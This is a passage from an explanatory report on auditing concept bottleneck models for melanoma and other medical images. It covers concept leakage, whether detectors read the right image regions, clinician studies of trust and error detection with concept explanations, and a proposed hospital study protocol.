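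To encourage this, developers can add a training penalty for wrong diagnoses made when every concept is set to its true value. The predictor then learns to diagnose from correct concepts plus the leftovers, as it must when a doctor makes corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga proves that, under certain assumptions, minimising the penalty achieves sufficiency. There is no such proof for localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that it emerges because networks tend to learn simple solutions, and reading a corrected concept from where the doctor entered it is simpler than copying it elsewhere.

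The main experiment used the bird photographs with only 22 of the 112 attributes. It compared an independent CBM, whose predictor trains on true labels and so can't learn to exploit leaked patterns, with a hybrid that had the 22 concepts plus 500 unnamed units:

| Measure | Independent CBM | Hybrid with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Species identified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept detection (AUROC) | 93.9% | 93.7% |
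| Five largest weights per class shared with an independent CBM | 4.45, compared with a second training run | 4.31 |

The hybrid was much more accurate than the independent model, detected the concepts about equally well and responded better to corrections. Its largest weights were on nearly the same concepts as the independent model's, whereas a hybrid without the penalty shared only about two of the top five. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that the leaky model is no less interpretable by the field's usual measures, and challenges critics to name a measure by which it is less interpretable.

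### Are the stated reasons all the reasons?

An auditor wants to know whether the output depended only on the concepts shown on the screen, and the hybrid model's output clearly did not. On at least a quarter of the test photographs, the hybrid identified the species correctly and the independent model did not. The obvious source of that advantage is the hybrid's 500 unnamed units.

The comparison of weights doesn't resolve her objection either, because it covers only the five largest. If five concepts contribute 1.0 each and 500 unnamed units contribute 0.02 each, the five concepts rank highest but total only 5.0, while the unnamed units total 10.0. Reporting the unnamed units' share of the total contributions would have been a better test.

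Espinosa Zarlenga anticipates part of this objection and replies that no model with incomplete concepts can fully explain its predictions, whether it leaks or not. This reply confuses explaining what species a bird is with explaining the model's output. If a predictor uses only the listed concepts, they fully explain its output, however short the list is. A short list reduces accuracy, and the independent model gets more than half the species wrong, but an auditor can reproduce each mistake from 22 named scores. For the hybrid, she needs 522 numbers, only 22 of which stand for named concepts.

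The paper also sets aside the danger that leaked information includes shortcuts, which Espinosa Zarlenga calls a legitimate concern but regards as a general weakness of deep networks. For an auditor this danger is central, because she would expect to find a shortcut such as the ruler in the unnamed units. To audit for shortcuts, she would have to examine those units with the methods used for black boxes.

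As with concept embeddings, a dermatologist may still prefer the more accurate model for clinical work. But a tribunal that has to establish why the model missed a melanoma needs either a model without hidden inputs or a measurement of how much those inputs affected that prediction.

The two sides agree more on design than their papers' titles suggest. Almudévar and colleagues propose, as future work, an additional unnamed variable to hold the useful information missing from the list, so that the named scores would not have to carry it. Espinosa Zarlenga's localisation condition requires a similar separation. A hospital could require both a strong penalty on the named scores and a single residual shown on its own line in every explanation. It would still have to test the named scores, because information can leak through them even when there is a separate residual.

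With that design, an expert can examine the missed melanoma by setting the residual to its average value, rounding the concept scores and recalculating the output. If the output is still "nevus", the named concepts were enough to produce it, and the tribunal can ask whether they were correct. If it changes to "melanoma", the concepts on the screen did not account for the decision. The expert can do this only if the hospital stored the residual and the exact scores, because a record of "veil: present" does not show whether the score was 0.55 or 0.95.

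## Checking that a concept is read from the right evidence

An expert can recalculate the prediction for the missed melanoma from its stored concept scores, but she can't check whether the score for "irregular pigment network" came from the pigment network, because the concept detector is still a black box. If clinics usually laid rulers beside moles with irregular networks, the detector may have learned to respond to the ruler and still be right about the network in nearly every training photograph.

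This fault differs from leakage, which is extra information in a score. If rulers and irregular networks always occurred together, a score based on the ruler would match the dermatologist's label every time and contain no extra information. Nobody would notice the mistake until a clinic stopped using rulers.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2024) calls the missing property locality. A detector respects locality if its score for a concept depends only on the part of the image that someone would need to recognise that concept. In the paper's experiments, adding a side channel for information not covered by the named concepts did not improve locality, although it can reduce leakage.

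### Maps of wings and legs

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) made saliency maps for single concepts instead of the final output. They used concept bottleneck models for birds and chose training photographs on which the models had scored the concept correctly. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird. All three saliency methods they tried produced maps for "leg colour" that missed the leg.

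Their knee x-ray experiments help separate this fault from leakage. With only one concept in the bottleneck, jointly trained models predicted the knee grade with an error of 0.44 to 0.50. A predictor given the true value of the same concept had an error of 0.59 to 0.80, so the joint models' scores must have contained extra information about the grade. Independently trained models had errors of 0.58 to 0.79, about the same as the predictor given the true value. Yet the wing map of an independently trained bird model also covered the whole bird. Independent training may therefore limit leakage but still leave a detector dependent on the wrong part of the image.

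The saliency maps are weak evidence on their own. The paper shows only a few birds and judges the maps by eye, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods don't suit this task. A map can highlight regions that hardly affect the score, or miss regions that do affect it. A map that highlights the wrong part of a photograph is a good reason to alter the photograph and measure how the score changes.

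### Editing the mole, then the ruler

Suppose a photograph shows a melanoma with an irregular pigment network and a ruler along the bottom edge. The auditor makes three altered copies. In one, she replaces the network with even brown pigment. In another, she replaces the ruler with skin. In the last, she replaces a ruler-sized strip of bare skin with similar skin, to find out whether editing alone disturbs the detector. Here are invented scores for "irregular pigment network" from two detectors:

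| Photograph | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Network replaced with even pigment | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Ruler replaced with skin | 0.88 | 0.35 |
| Strip of bare skin replaced | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Both detectors are right about the original image. Detector A's score falls when the network disappears but barely changes when the ruler disappears. Detector B's score depends mostly on the ruler.

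That could change the diagnosis. The invented three-concept model from earlier, with the veil at 0.2 and symmetry at 0.7, gives the original photograph a melanoma probability of 59%. If detector B supplies the network score and the other scores stay the same, removing the ruler lowers the sum from 0.35 to −0.75 and the probability to 32%. The model would then classify the same melanoma as a nevus at a clinic that didn't use rulers.

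The auditor should repeat the edits on many photographs and decide beforehand how large a change counts as a failure. Some concepts, such as symmetry, involve the whole mole, so she can test them only by editing the surroundings.

Raman and colleagues ran both edits on photographs of birds and everyday scenes, and on simple drawings in which each position held either a triangle or a square. They blacked out the region of a concept, then the region of an unrelated concept, and measured how far the original concept's score moved on average:

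| Images and model | Own region hidden | Unrelated region hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings, standard CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 |
| Drawings, concept embeddings | 0.380 | 0.355 |
| Everyday scenes, standard CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 |
| Birds, standard CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 |
| Birds, label-free CBM | 0.053 | 0.052 |
| Birds, concept embeddings | 0.035 | 0.034 |

The standard CBM for drawings did well: hiding a shape changed that shape's score far more than hiding another shape did. For birds, the scores changed little, and by almost the same amount whichever part the researchers hid. The changes were small partly because most attributes are absent from any one bird, and a score near zero can't fall much. But even large patches over the tail had little effect on confident scores for tail colour and tail shape, so the detector was probably inferring those attributes from the rest of the bird.

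The labels may have encouraged detectors to rely on the wrong parts of the bird. Every bird of a species was given the same attributes, so a photograph had a label for tail colour even when the tail was hidden. A detector could get that label right only by using other parts of the bird. A hospital can avoid the problem by letting dermatologists mark a sign as "not visible" and leaving those labels out of training.

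Raman and colleagues recommend concept embeddings, among other designs, as a partial remedy because they did better on a separate test with deliberately misleading changes. The masking results don't support that advice. On the drawings, embeddings made the score for one shape depend much more on other shapes, and on the birds, the scores barely responded to the relevant region.

A detector may also react to the black patch itself, as networks did to the grey areas in ACE. *ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) attributes this problem to artefacts along the edge of the filled area. Raman and colleagues got similar results on bird images when they used patches of average colour instead, which makes it less likely that their detectors were reacting to the black patches themselves. For moles, a realistic edit approved by a dermatologist is safer than a patch.

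*Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) removes the whole background and measures the accuracy of both the concepts and the final prediction. An auditor should also record both. After an edit, several wrong concept scores may happen to cancel out, leaving the diagnosis correct but the explanation on the screen wrong.

### Separating signs that occur together

Editing cannot easily separate signs that overlap, such as an irregular network and multiple colours in the same part of a mole, so the auditor needs photographs in which one sign is present without the other.

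A detector can be accurate without using the sign it is named after. Raman and colleagues derive a limit on the error of a detector that uses only other concepts:

error ≤ α + (1 − β)ˢ

Here s is the number of helpful clues from other concepts, α is how often a clue misleads, and β is the smallest share of images in which any one clue appears. With four clues that each mislead 5% of the time and appear in half the images, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.5⁴, or about 11%. Such a detector could be right about the pigment network in 89% of moles without using it. The 0.5⁴ term assumes that the clues occur independently, which signs of melanoma probably don't, so the 89% is only an illustration. Still, a concept accuracy of 89% on ordinary photographs is poor evidence that the detector responds to the right sign.

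*SUB* (2025) tests this with synthetic pictures of birds in which one attribute is replaced by another that the species doesn't normally have. On ordinary photographs, the CBMs it tested got up to 96.7% of attributes right. On the synthetic pictures, the best model detected the new attribute only 45.7% of the time, compared with 94.0% for human annotators. Models that correctly dropped the old attribute often missed the new one, so some of them may have just marked few attributes as present. Synthetic pictures may also cause detection errors for reasons unrelated to the swap. But the gap is large, and people had little trouble with the same pictures.

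*Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that the linear classifiers behind concept activation vectors also often reach high accuracy while relying heavily on features that merely occur with the concept. An auditor who uses one to test a finished model should therefore check it on images that show the concept without those features, and the features without the concept, before trusting the result.

More varied training data can help. Raman and colleagues looked for the largest difference in a concept's score between two images with the same true value for that concept, which should be small. The difference shrank as the training images covered more combinations of concepts. With half of the available combinations, it was 0.06 for the drawings and 0.14 for the birds and everyday scenes. Developers of a melanoma model would need photographs of nevi with rulers, melanomas without rulers, and veils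 on moles with regular networks. Some combinations will be rare, so a hospital should ask the vendor how many photographs of each combination the model was trained on.

### Repeating the tests by clinic, camera and skin tone

A detector can have a low overall failure rate and still fail often in one group. Suppose an auditor removes the pigment network from 200 photographs and the detector's score stays high in 17 of them, a failure rate of 8.5%. If 9 of the failures are among 180 photographs of light skin and 8 are among 20 of dark skin, the rates are 5% and 40%. The same can happen with a clinic that supplied only a few of the photographs. The auditor therefore needs enough photographs from each group to estimate its failure rate separately.

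Even for a trivial change to the images, results from one source may not hold for another. In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) added the logo of Britain's National Health Service (NHS) to retinal photographs from four public collections and compared which image regions seemed to matter for each concept before and after. For one system's "optic disc" concept (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye), the overlap between those regions was 0.98 in one collection and 0.45 in another, where 1 means complete overlap. Ten photographs from each collection are too few to estimate how much sources differ, but the difference is a reason to test each source separately.

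The auditor can easily imitate changes in equipment by altering a photograph's contrast, colour balance and sharpness within the range that the hospital's cameras produce. She can then check that the concept scores stay roughly the same. She can't imitate skin tone as convincingly, because pigment also changes how a lesion looks, so she needs photographs of real patients with different skin tones.

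### Small changes designed to fool the detector

The strictest test searches for the most damaging change outside the concept's region. For concept j and image x, Raman and colleagues calculate

largest change = max |gⱼ(x′) − gⱼ(x)|

where gⱼ is the detector's score for the concept and x′ can be any image that matches x inside the region. They average the result over the concepts. They call this measure "locality leakage", although it doesn't measure leakage of the diagnosis.

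The researchers used the drawings because the shape in each position was independent of the others, so other positions held no clues about it. All the detectors scored every concept correctly on ordinary drawings. Even so, the search could change their scores by at least 0.4 on average, and by more than 0.9 for the deepest, seven-layer detectors. Some fairly slight changes had nearly the full effect. Two common training remedies could not bring the average change in score much below 0.6 without reducing accuracy.

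The seven-layer CBM failed this test completely but did well when the researchers hid whole shapes, which shows that its scores depended mainly on the right shape under ordinary changes. The patterns used in this test are unlikely to appear in a photograph by chance, so failing this test alone is not a strong reason to reject a detector for clinical use. However, it does mean that someone could alter a concept score by editing the photograph outside the mole, so the hospital should store its photographs where nobody can change them.

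### Models that trace concepts to pixels

Some developers have tried to make the evidence for each concept visible inside the model. Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, build a classifier from layers without constant terms, so that for any one image the whole calculation amounts to multiplying the pixels by a table of weights. A sparse autoencoder inside the model supplies the concepts. Two sums then hold exactly:

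concept activation = sum of pixel contributions

class score = sum of concept contributions

Suppose an "irregular network" concept has an activation of 3.0, of which 2.4 comes from the mole, 0.5 from the ruler and 0.1 from the skin. The auditor can see that the ruler supplied a sixth of the activation without using a separate saliency method to estimate that share. But the table of weights depends on the image. Removing the ruler would change the weights for the remaining pixels too, so the activation might not fall by exactly 0.5. She would still need to edit the ruler out of the photograph to find out what difference it made.

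On ImageNet, FaCT models lost less than three percentage points of accuracy compared with similar models without the concept layer. When the researchers deleted concepts in order of their contributions, the class score fell faster than when they used older measures of importance, which supports the claim that the contributions reflect what the model computes. In a user study, 38 volunteers rated the concepts much easier to interpret than the model's ordinary units.

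FaCT's concepts have no names, however, because the model finds them automatically. When the researchers used a separate tool to name them, it labelled one concept "flexible", while the researchers describe it as limbs. A dermatologist could see which part of an image activated a concept, but someone would first have to establish that the concept matched the sign she had in mind.

*Towards Fine-Grained and Verifiable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the named concepts and uses an image generator to show where they appear. Its generative CBM converts a photograph into the generator's internal code and predicts the concepts from that code. To locate a concept such as "irregular network", it shifts the code along that concept's direction, towards more or less of the concept, redraws the image each time and marks the pixels that change most. If that direction also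 includes rulers, a ruler in the photograph may change in the redrawn images.

On 3,611 skin photographs with seven melanoma concepts, the model had an average F1 score of 63%, the same as the best competing model. On chest x-rays it scored 39%, the same as a standard CBM. So the design did not make concept detection worse, but many concept scores were wrong.

The evidence that the method locates concepts more accurately is weaker. Fang and colleagues compare example maps by eye but don't measure how well they match the true regions, although the skin dataset included expert markings that would have let them do so. The method also keeps at most about the top 5% of changed pixels in each redrawn image, so the marked area will be small even if the concept affects much of the picture. A generator that redraws rulers badly may also hide the fault the auditor is looking for.

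### An audit that needs only images and scores

Mollapour and colleagues designed ConceptSMILE to audit existing concept detectors without access to their internals. It divides an image into about seven regions, blacks out different combinations, and records how much each concept score changes. A simple model then learns to predict the change from which regions were blacked out, with more weight on images that stay close to the original. The regions that most affect this model's predictions serve as the explanation of the concept score.

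The researchers tested ConceptSMILE on 40 retinal photographs, with 50 altered versions of each. They audited two systems: MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and a general vision-language model that answers questions about them. For MedSAM's "lesion" concept, the regions that ConceptSMILE ranked as important matched the actual lesions poorly, with an AUROC between 0.18 and 0.41 across the four collections (0.5 is chance). The match was better for blood vessels, at 0.58 to 0.91. A hospital could therefore not use this evidence to approve or reject MedSAM as a whole, and would have to decide concept by concept.

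The preprint's most prominent result, an R² of 0.85 for MedSAM, measures how well the simple model predicts changes in MedSAM's score. It doesn't show whether MedSAM uses the right evidence, because a simple model could predict those changes perfectly even for a detector that depends entirely on a ruler. The location scores reported for the vision-language model also need checking, because several match, to four decimal places, figures that the preprint gives elsewhere for the simple model's prediction accuracy.

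Because there are only seven regions, a small lesion shares its region with much healthy tissue, which may explain some of the poor results. Mollapour and colleagues acknowledge that black patches are unrealistic, that the method doesn't prove what caused a score, and that no clinicians took part. For a melanoma model, an auditor would do better to draw separate regions by hand for the mole, its border, the ruler and the surrounding skin.

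The researchers had planned to include Google's Gemini but had to leave it out, because their many requests with altered retinal images seemed to trigger the provider's safety or usage restrictions. Testing 200 photographs with 50 edits each takes 10,000 requests. A hospital that buys an online service should get written permission for this kind of testing before signing the contract.

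## Testing whether clinicians judge better with concept explanations

A concept detector can base its score for every sign on the right part of the mole and still not help the dermatologist who sees the scores. She may ignore them, misunderstand them or take them as a reason to accept a wrong diagnosis. Few developers test whether the scores help. *Human-centered AI as a framework guiding the development of image-based diagnostic tools* reports that, among papers that used AI to classify skin lesions, only 3 of 37 from 2019 and 3 of 93 from 2023 compared dermatologists' performance with and without the AI.

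### Understanding, trust, accuracy and error detection

Suppose a model wrongly labels a melanoma "nevus" and gives "symmetrical pattern" as its main reason. Researchers could measure four effects of that explanation on a dermatologist:

- Understanding: can she predict how the output would change if the pattern were asymmetrical?
- Trust: does she say that she trusts the model, or act as if she does?
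- Accuracy: does she diagnose more moles correctly when she sees explanations?
- Error detection: does she reject this output?

A hospital that relies on doctors to catch the model's mistakes needs evidence that concept explanations help them do so, because understanding, trust and accuracy can all improve even if doctors catch no more mistakes.

Hatherley and colleagues cite a study by Xinru Wang and Ming Yin in which post-hoc explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change if its input changed. But a dermatologist could know how the model treats symmetrical moles and still not notice that the mole they are examining is asymmetrical.

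Trust is the easiest effect to measure, and researchers usually measure it by asking people. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* (Strong, Rogers and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 140 studies, 57 of which measured trust. Forty-one of those 57 used self-reports such as questionnaires, and only 6 checked whether clinicians' trust matched the AI's actual performance. Self-reports are especially weak evidence about explanations. Hatherley and colleagues mention an experiment by Malin Eiband and colleagues in which people reported similar levels of trust whether they received genuine explanations or placebos with no real information.

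Accuracy looks more objective, but it combines two kinds of success. If there are only two possible diagnoses,

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r

Here p is the share of the model's outputs that are right, a is the share of right outputs the dermatologist accepts, and r is the share of wrong outputs she rejects. Suppose the model is right 80% of the time. Without explanations, she accepts 80% of its right outputs and rejects 40% of its wrong ones, so her accuracy is 0.64 + 0.08 = 72%. With explanations, she accepts 90% of the right outputs but rejects only 20% of the wrong ones. Her accuracy rises to 0.72 + 0.04 = 76%, although she catches half as many of the model's errors.

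### A model that counts signs of melanoma

Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) describe their study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, as the first large one of how clinicians use explainable AI in dermatology. Fourteen dermatologists labelled 3,611 dermatoscopic images of 1,981 lesions. They chose from eight features of nevi and ten of melanomas, including grey patterns, white lines, and black dots at the edge of the lesion, and marked where they saw each one. The dermatologists knew each lesion's confirmed diagnosis, so they may have looked harder for melanoma features in melanomas.

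The team trained a network to detect these features. The system outputs "melanoma" if it detects at least two melanoma features, and "nevus" otherwise. This makes it a CBM with an unusually simple predictor, which a dermatologist can in principle check by counting the detected melanoma features. Its balanced accuracy was 81%, compared with 80% for an ordinary network with the same backbone.

Between July and December 2022, clinicians diagnosed the same 15 lesions in three phases. One of the 15 was a repeat, included to measure each clinician's consistency. In the first phase they diagnosed the lesions without help, picked features from the list and marked them on the image. In the second they saw the model's diagnosis. In the third they also saw an explanation, which named the detected features, outlined them on the image and described the evidence for them as strong or weak. At least two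 weeks passed between phases, and the researchers did not tell the clinicians that the lesions were the same.

The study was finished by 116 people: 82 board-certified dermatologists, 33 residents and a nurse consultant. Seven of them joined in the second phase, from a pilot study, so the comparison with unaided diagnosis covers only the other 109.

| Measure | Unaided | Plain AI | AI with explanations |
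|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 66.2% | 72.3% | 73.2% |
| Agreement with the model | Not applicable | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Agreement with the model when it was wrong | Not applicable | 63.0% | 67.9% |

Clinicians were clearly more accurate when they saw the model's diagnosis. Adding explanations made no statistically significant difference to accuracy. With explanations, 52 clinicians improved, 34 got worse and 30 stayed the same. Their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by an average of 12% and their trust in the model by 18%, both statistically significant increases. The explanations may therefore have made clinicians more confident without measurably improving their accuracy.

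Agreement with wrong outputs rose by 4.8 percentage points, which was not significant either. The 95% confidence interval, from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9, is wide partly because each clinician saw only about three wrong outputs. The study can't distinguish a 10-point increase, which would be a serious problem, from a 1-point increase, which would hardly matter. But the interval makes it unlikely that the explanations improved error detection as much as a hospital would hope.

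#### Where the small gain came from

The published averages allow a rough estimate of the two kinds of success. If the model was right about 81% of the time, the agreement figures imply that clinicians accepted about 80% of its right outputs without explanations and 82% with them. For every 100 outputs, that gives:

| | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|
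| Plain AI | 65 of 81 | 7 of 19 | 72 |
| AI with explanations | 67 of 81 | 6 of 19 | 73 |

The totals closely match the reported accuracy. Any gain seems to have come from clinicians accepting more correct outputs, while they caught slightly fewer errors. These differences are small and could be due to chance. Accuracy is also a poor test of oversight, because a clinician who accepted every output would have caught no errors but, by this estimate, still scored about 81%, well above the average participant.

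The labels "strong" and "weak" evidence were supposed to help clinicians know when to be sceptical. On a scale from 1 to 10, their average trust in the model was 6.95 when it was certain and 6.96 when it was not. Their confidence in their own diagnoses was only slightly lower for the uncertain outputs, 7.69 compared with 7.82.

Poor explanations for nevi may have weakened the results. The most common one was "melanoma simulator", meaning a nevus that looks like a melanoma, because one annotator had chosen it for most nevi. The term hardly describes a visible feature, since a dermatologist can apply it only after deciding that the lesion is a nevus. Many participants disagreed with it. Clinicians trusted the model somewhat more when its features overlapped with their own for melanomas (a correlation of 0.23), but not for nevi.

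Experience may also affect how much explanations help. People involved in regular scientific discussion of dermoscopy (examining skin with a dermatoscope) gained more from explanations than from plain AI. Those who rarely performed dermoscopy did best with plain AI and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. The overall correlation between experience and benefit was weak, at 0.2, but terms like "thick reticular lines" could plausibly help only people who already use them.

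#### Everyone saw the explanations last

All participants went through the phases in the same order and saw the lesions in the same order. By the third phase, they were seeing each lesion for the third time and the model's diagnosis for the second. Familiarity alone could have raised their confidence and made them more willing to agree with the model, and boredom could have lowered their accuracy. The first phase had also given them practice with the list of features that the explanations used.

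The two-week gaps make it less likely that participants remembered individual lesions, but they could still have grown used to the task and the model. A control group that repeated the plain AI phase would have shown how much the results change without any explanation. Chanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell which part of the explanation had an effect, because the text, outlines and evidence labels appeared together.

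### Following dermatologists' eyes

A follow-up by some of the same researchers had a better result. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025), 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images, first with AI support but no explanations and then, about three weeks later, with explanations. Balanced accuracy rose significantly, from 79.9% to 82.7%. Thirty-four dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

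The researchers suggest three reasons why their result differed from the 2024 one. The dermatologists only had to diagnose, without rating their confidence and trust. The model was more accurate, at 86.5% on internal test images, though only 76.9% on images from a clinic left out of training. And the screen showed only the most confident explanation, whereas the earlier study, by their account, showed every predicted feature, including doubtful ones.

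The last reason is uncertain. According to the methods section of the 2024 paper, the explanations covered only features that the model had detected with certainty, or the single most certain feature if there were none. If that is right, the two displays were more alike than the later paper suggests. A "melanoma" output could also have appeared with only one feature on the screen, although the model needed two. In that case, the dermatologist could not have checked the output by counting features.

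A more accurate model matters because clinicians who agree with it are right more often. The two results may also differ less than "significant" and "not significant" suggest, since clinicians' accuracy rose in both studies. The 2025 study also used the same fixed order, so familiarity could explain part of its gain.

The two models also differ in a way that the researchers don't offer as a reason. The 2024 model computed its diagnosis from the features. The team gave the 2025 model separate output layers for the diagnosis and the features so that it could learn from images without feature labels. Its features therefore don't determine its diagnosis, and the explanation on the screen may not be the reason for the diagnosis. The positive result shows that dermatologists can benefit from such explanations, but a hospital can't assume that a CBM would have the same effect.

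#### Did they catch more errors?

The main results don't separate right model outputs that dermatologists accepted from wrong ones they rejected. The change in each can be calculated from the published counts for the 25 dermatologists who wore a dedicated eye tracker. Their accuracy rose from 84.0% to 86.3%, or about 9 more correct diagnoses out of 400, which is not a significant gain on its own. Over the same 400 diagnoses, their agreement with the model rose by 13, from 342 to 355. Because there were only two possible diagnoses, these changes imply that the dermatologists accepted about 11 more right outputs and rejected about 2 fewer wrong ones.

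The other 51, whom the researchers tracked by webcam, may have done better. Their accuracy rose by 3.2 points, while their agreement with the model hardly changed, from 302 to 303 of 353 diagnoses. This would suggest that they caught more errors, but the 353 diagnoses are less than half of the group's total, so the comparison is unreliable.

The eye-tracking results are somewhat reassuring, because disagreeing with the AI evidently made dermatologists look harder. With the plain AI, their eyes came to rest on an average of 19.6 points when they disagreed with it and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. The higher counts with explanations may only mean that there was more on the screen to look at, and eye movements can't show whether someone was weighing the explanation or was confused by it.

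### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Bad advice can mislead doctors even when it comes without an explanation. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies, describes automation bias as the tendency to over-rely on automated systems, and algorithmic aversion as the opposite.

A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives the starkest figures, which Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested BI-RADS categories that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly fell:

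| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures show that even very experienced readers can follow bad advice, but they don't predict what happens in a clinic, because real products make far fewer mistakes than 12 in 40 and no patient depended on the readings. Experience offered more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study with only nine readers in which AI marked harmless blood vessels as suspected aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63.3% of these scans as unremarkable without AI but only 23.3% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63.3% as unremarkable both times.

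False reassurance is closer to the case of the missed melanoma. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Their median sensitivity for cancers the AI failed to flag was 71% when they read alone and 39% with AI support. A dermatologist who sees the label "nevus" may likewise stop looking. A list of benign features might reassure her further, or it might include one she can see is wrong.

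#### Evidence from other kinds of explanation

Saliency maps have improved error detection in at least one study. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave heat maps to experts doing visual inspection tasks. According to Hatherley and colleagues, radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest x-rays were 4.7 points more accurate with the maps than with AI that gave no maps. Experts who had the maps were more likely to follow correct outputs and to overrule wrong ones. This benefit may depend on the task. A radiologist can check the highlighted spot for a lesion, but a map may be less useful to a dermatologist, who already knows where the mole is.

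*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study with less encouraging results, in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with AI and 88.5% with AI and saliency maps. As in the 2024 melanoma study, nearly all of the gain came from the model's output. The additional gain from saliency maps was not significant.

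Rosenbacke and colleagues describe two more studies. In one, which used tables of patient data instead of images, 41 practitioners reviewed chemotherapy recommendations. They were more inclined to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but explanations did not help them identify the wrong ones. In the other, by Gaube and colleagues, marks on x-rays improved the diagnoses of 117 emergency and internal medicine physicians, but the benefit for 106 radiologists was not significant. This is roughly the reverse of the 2024 melanoma result, in which experts benefited most. Non-specialists can see from a mark on an x-ray where to look, but they have to know what a dermatological term means for it to help them.

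Some studies can't show whether explanations help people detect errors, because their participants never saw any. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, included only cases with correct diagnostic advice, to keep the study to a reasonable length. Any explanation that persuades people to accept the advice will look good in such a test.

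### Letting dermatologists correct the concepts

In both melanoma studies, dermatologists could read the features but not change them, so neither study tested the ability to correct features, which distinguishes a CBM from other explained models. Koh and colleagues reported gains from corrections, but they used a simulated expert who was never wrong. Real dermatologists would have to pick a score worth correcting, correct it accurately and then decide whether to believe the new output.

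The 2024 study gives a reason to expect difficulties, because the participants often saw different features in the same lesion. The researchers measured how far two people's choices overlapped:

overlap = 2 × (features both chose) / (features the first chose + features the second chose)

If one dermatologist chose grey patterns and white lines, and another chose grey patterns, black dots and thick lines, the overlap would be 2 × 1 / (2 + 3) = 0.4. The average over 5,165 pairs was 0.28. Some of the disagreement probably comes from differing diagnoses, since melanomas and nevi have separate lists of features. Still, corrections are likely to depend heavily on who makes them.

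With that model, one disputed feature could change the output. Suppose the model detects grey patterns and white lines, and therefore outputs "melanoma". One dermatologist accepts both features, so the output stays the same. Another thinks the white lines are a reflection and removes them. That leaves one melanoma feature, so the model now outputs "nevus". If the lesion is a melanoma, her correction has made a correct output wrong, and the new output appears to confirm her judgement.

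A study of corrections should compare them with simply overruling the model. Half of the dermatologists could edit the features and see the new output, while the other half could see the same features but only accept or reject the diagnosis. The researchers would count the outputs that corrections made wrong as well as those they made right. They should also compare the dermatologists' final diagnoses with the recalculated outputs to find out whether dermatologists trust the model more after editing its features.

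### A protocol for a hospital or vendor

The main measure should be the share of wrong outputs that dermatologists reject when they see concept explanations, compared with when they see the AI's output alone. The hospital should also decide in advance how far acceptance of right outputs may fall, because explanations that made dermatologists reject every output would score perfectly on the main measure.

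#### Conditions and order

The study needs to compare clinicians diagnosing unaided, with plain AI, and with AI plus concept explanations. Without the plain AI condition, researchers would attribute to the explanations gains that come from the model's diagnosis, which accounted for most of the gains in the 2024 study.

To avoid showing anyone the same mole twice, the hospital can divide the images into three sets of similar difficulty and randomly assign dermatologists to three groups:

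| | First session | Second session | Third session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Unaided, set A | Plain AI, set B | AI with concepts, set C |
| Group 2 | Plain AI, set C | AI with concepts, set A | Unaided, set B |
| Group 3 | AI with concepts, set B | Unaided, set C | Plain AI, set A |

Each condition appears once in each session and once with each set of images, so neither practice nor an easy set can favour any one condition. Dermatologists might still learn from the explanations and use what they learned in later sessions. The hospital can check for this by analysing the first session separately, although that session has only a third of the data.

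#### Planting errors

The images should include outputs that the hospital knows are wrong. Real mistakes by the model are best, because invented explanations may look odd. The study should cover at least three situations and report them separately:

- The diagnosis is wrong and so is a displayed concept, for instance "regular pigment network" on a mole whose network is plainly irregular.
- The diagnosis is wrong but every displayed concept is correct, because the list is too short or the weights are poor.
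- The diagnosis is right but a displayed concept is wrong.

Concept explanations should help most in the first situation. In the second, they could do harm because a dermatologist who finds each concept correct may feel reassured about the diagnosis. The third tests whether she rejects a correct diagnosis because of one wrong detail.

The number of wrong outputs matters more than the total number of images. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejected errors from 37% to 47%, a study needs about 380 readings of wrong outputs in each condition, if the readings are independent. In a pilot for the 2025 study, dermatologists grew tired after more than 20 images. With 20 images per session, 5 of them with wrong outputs, the hospital would need 76 dermatologists, so smaller hospitals would have to run a study together. Readings by the same person or of the same mole tend to be similar,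 so a statistician should adjust the number of dermatologists.

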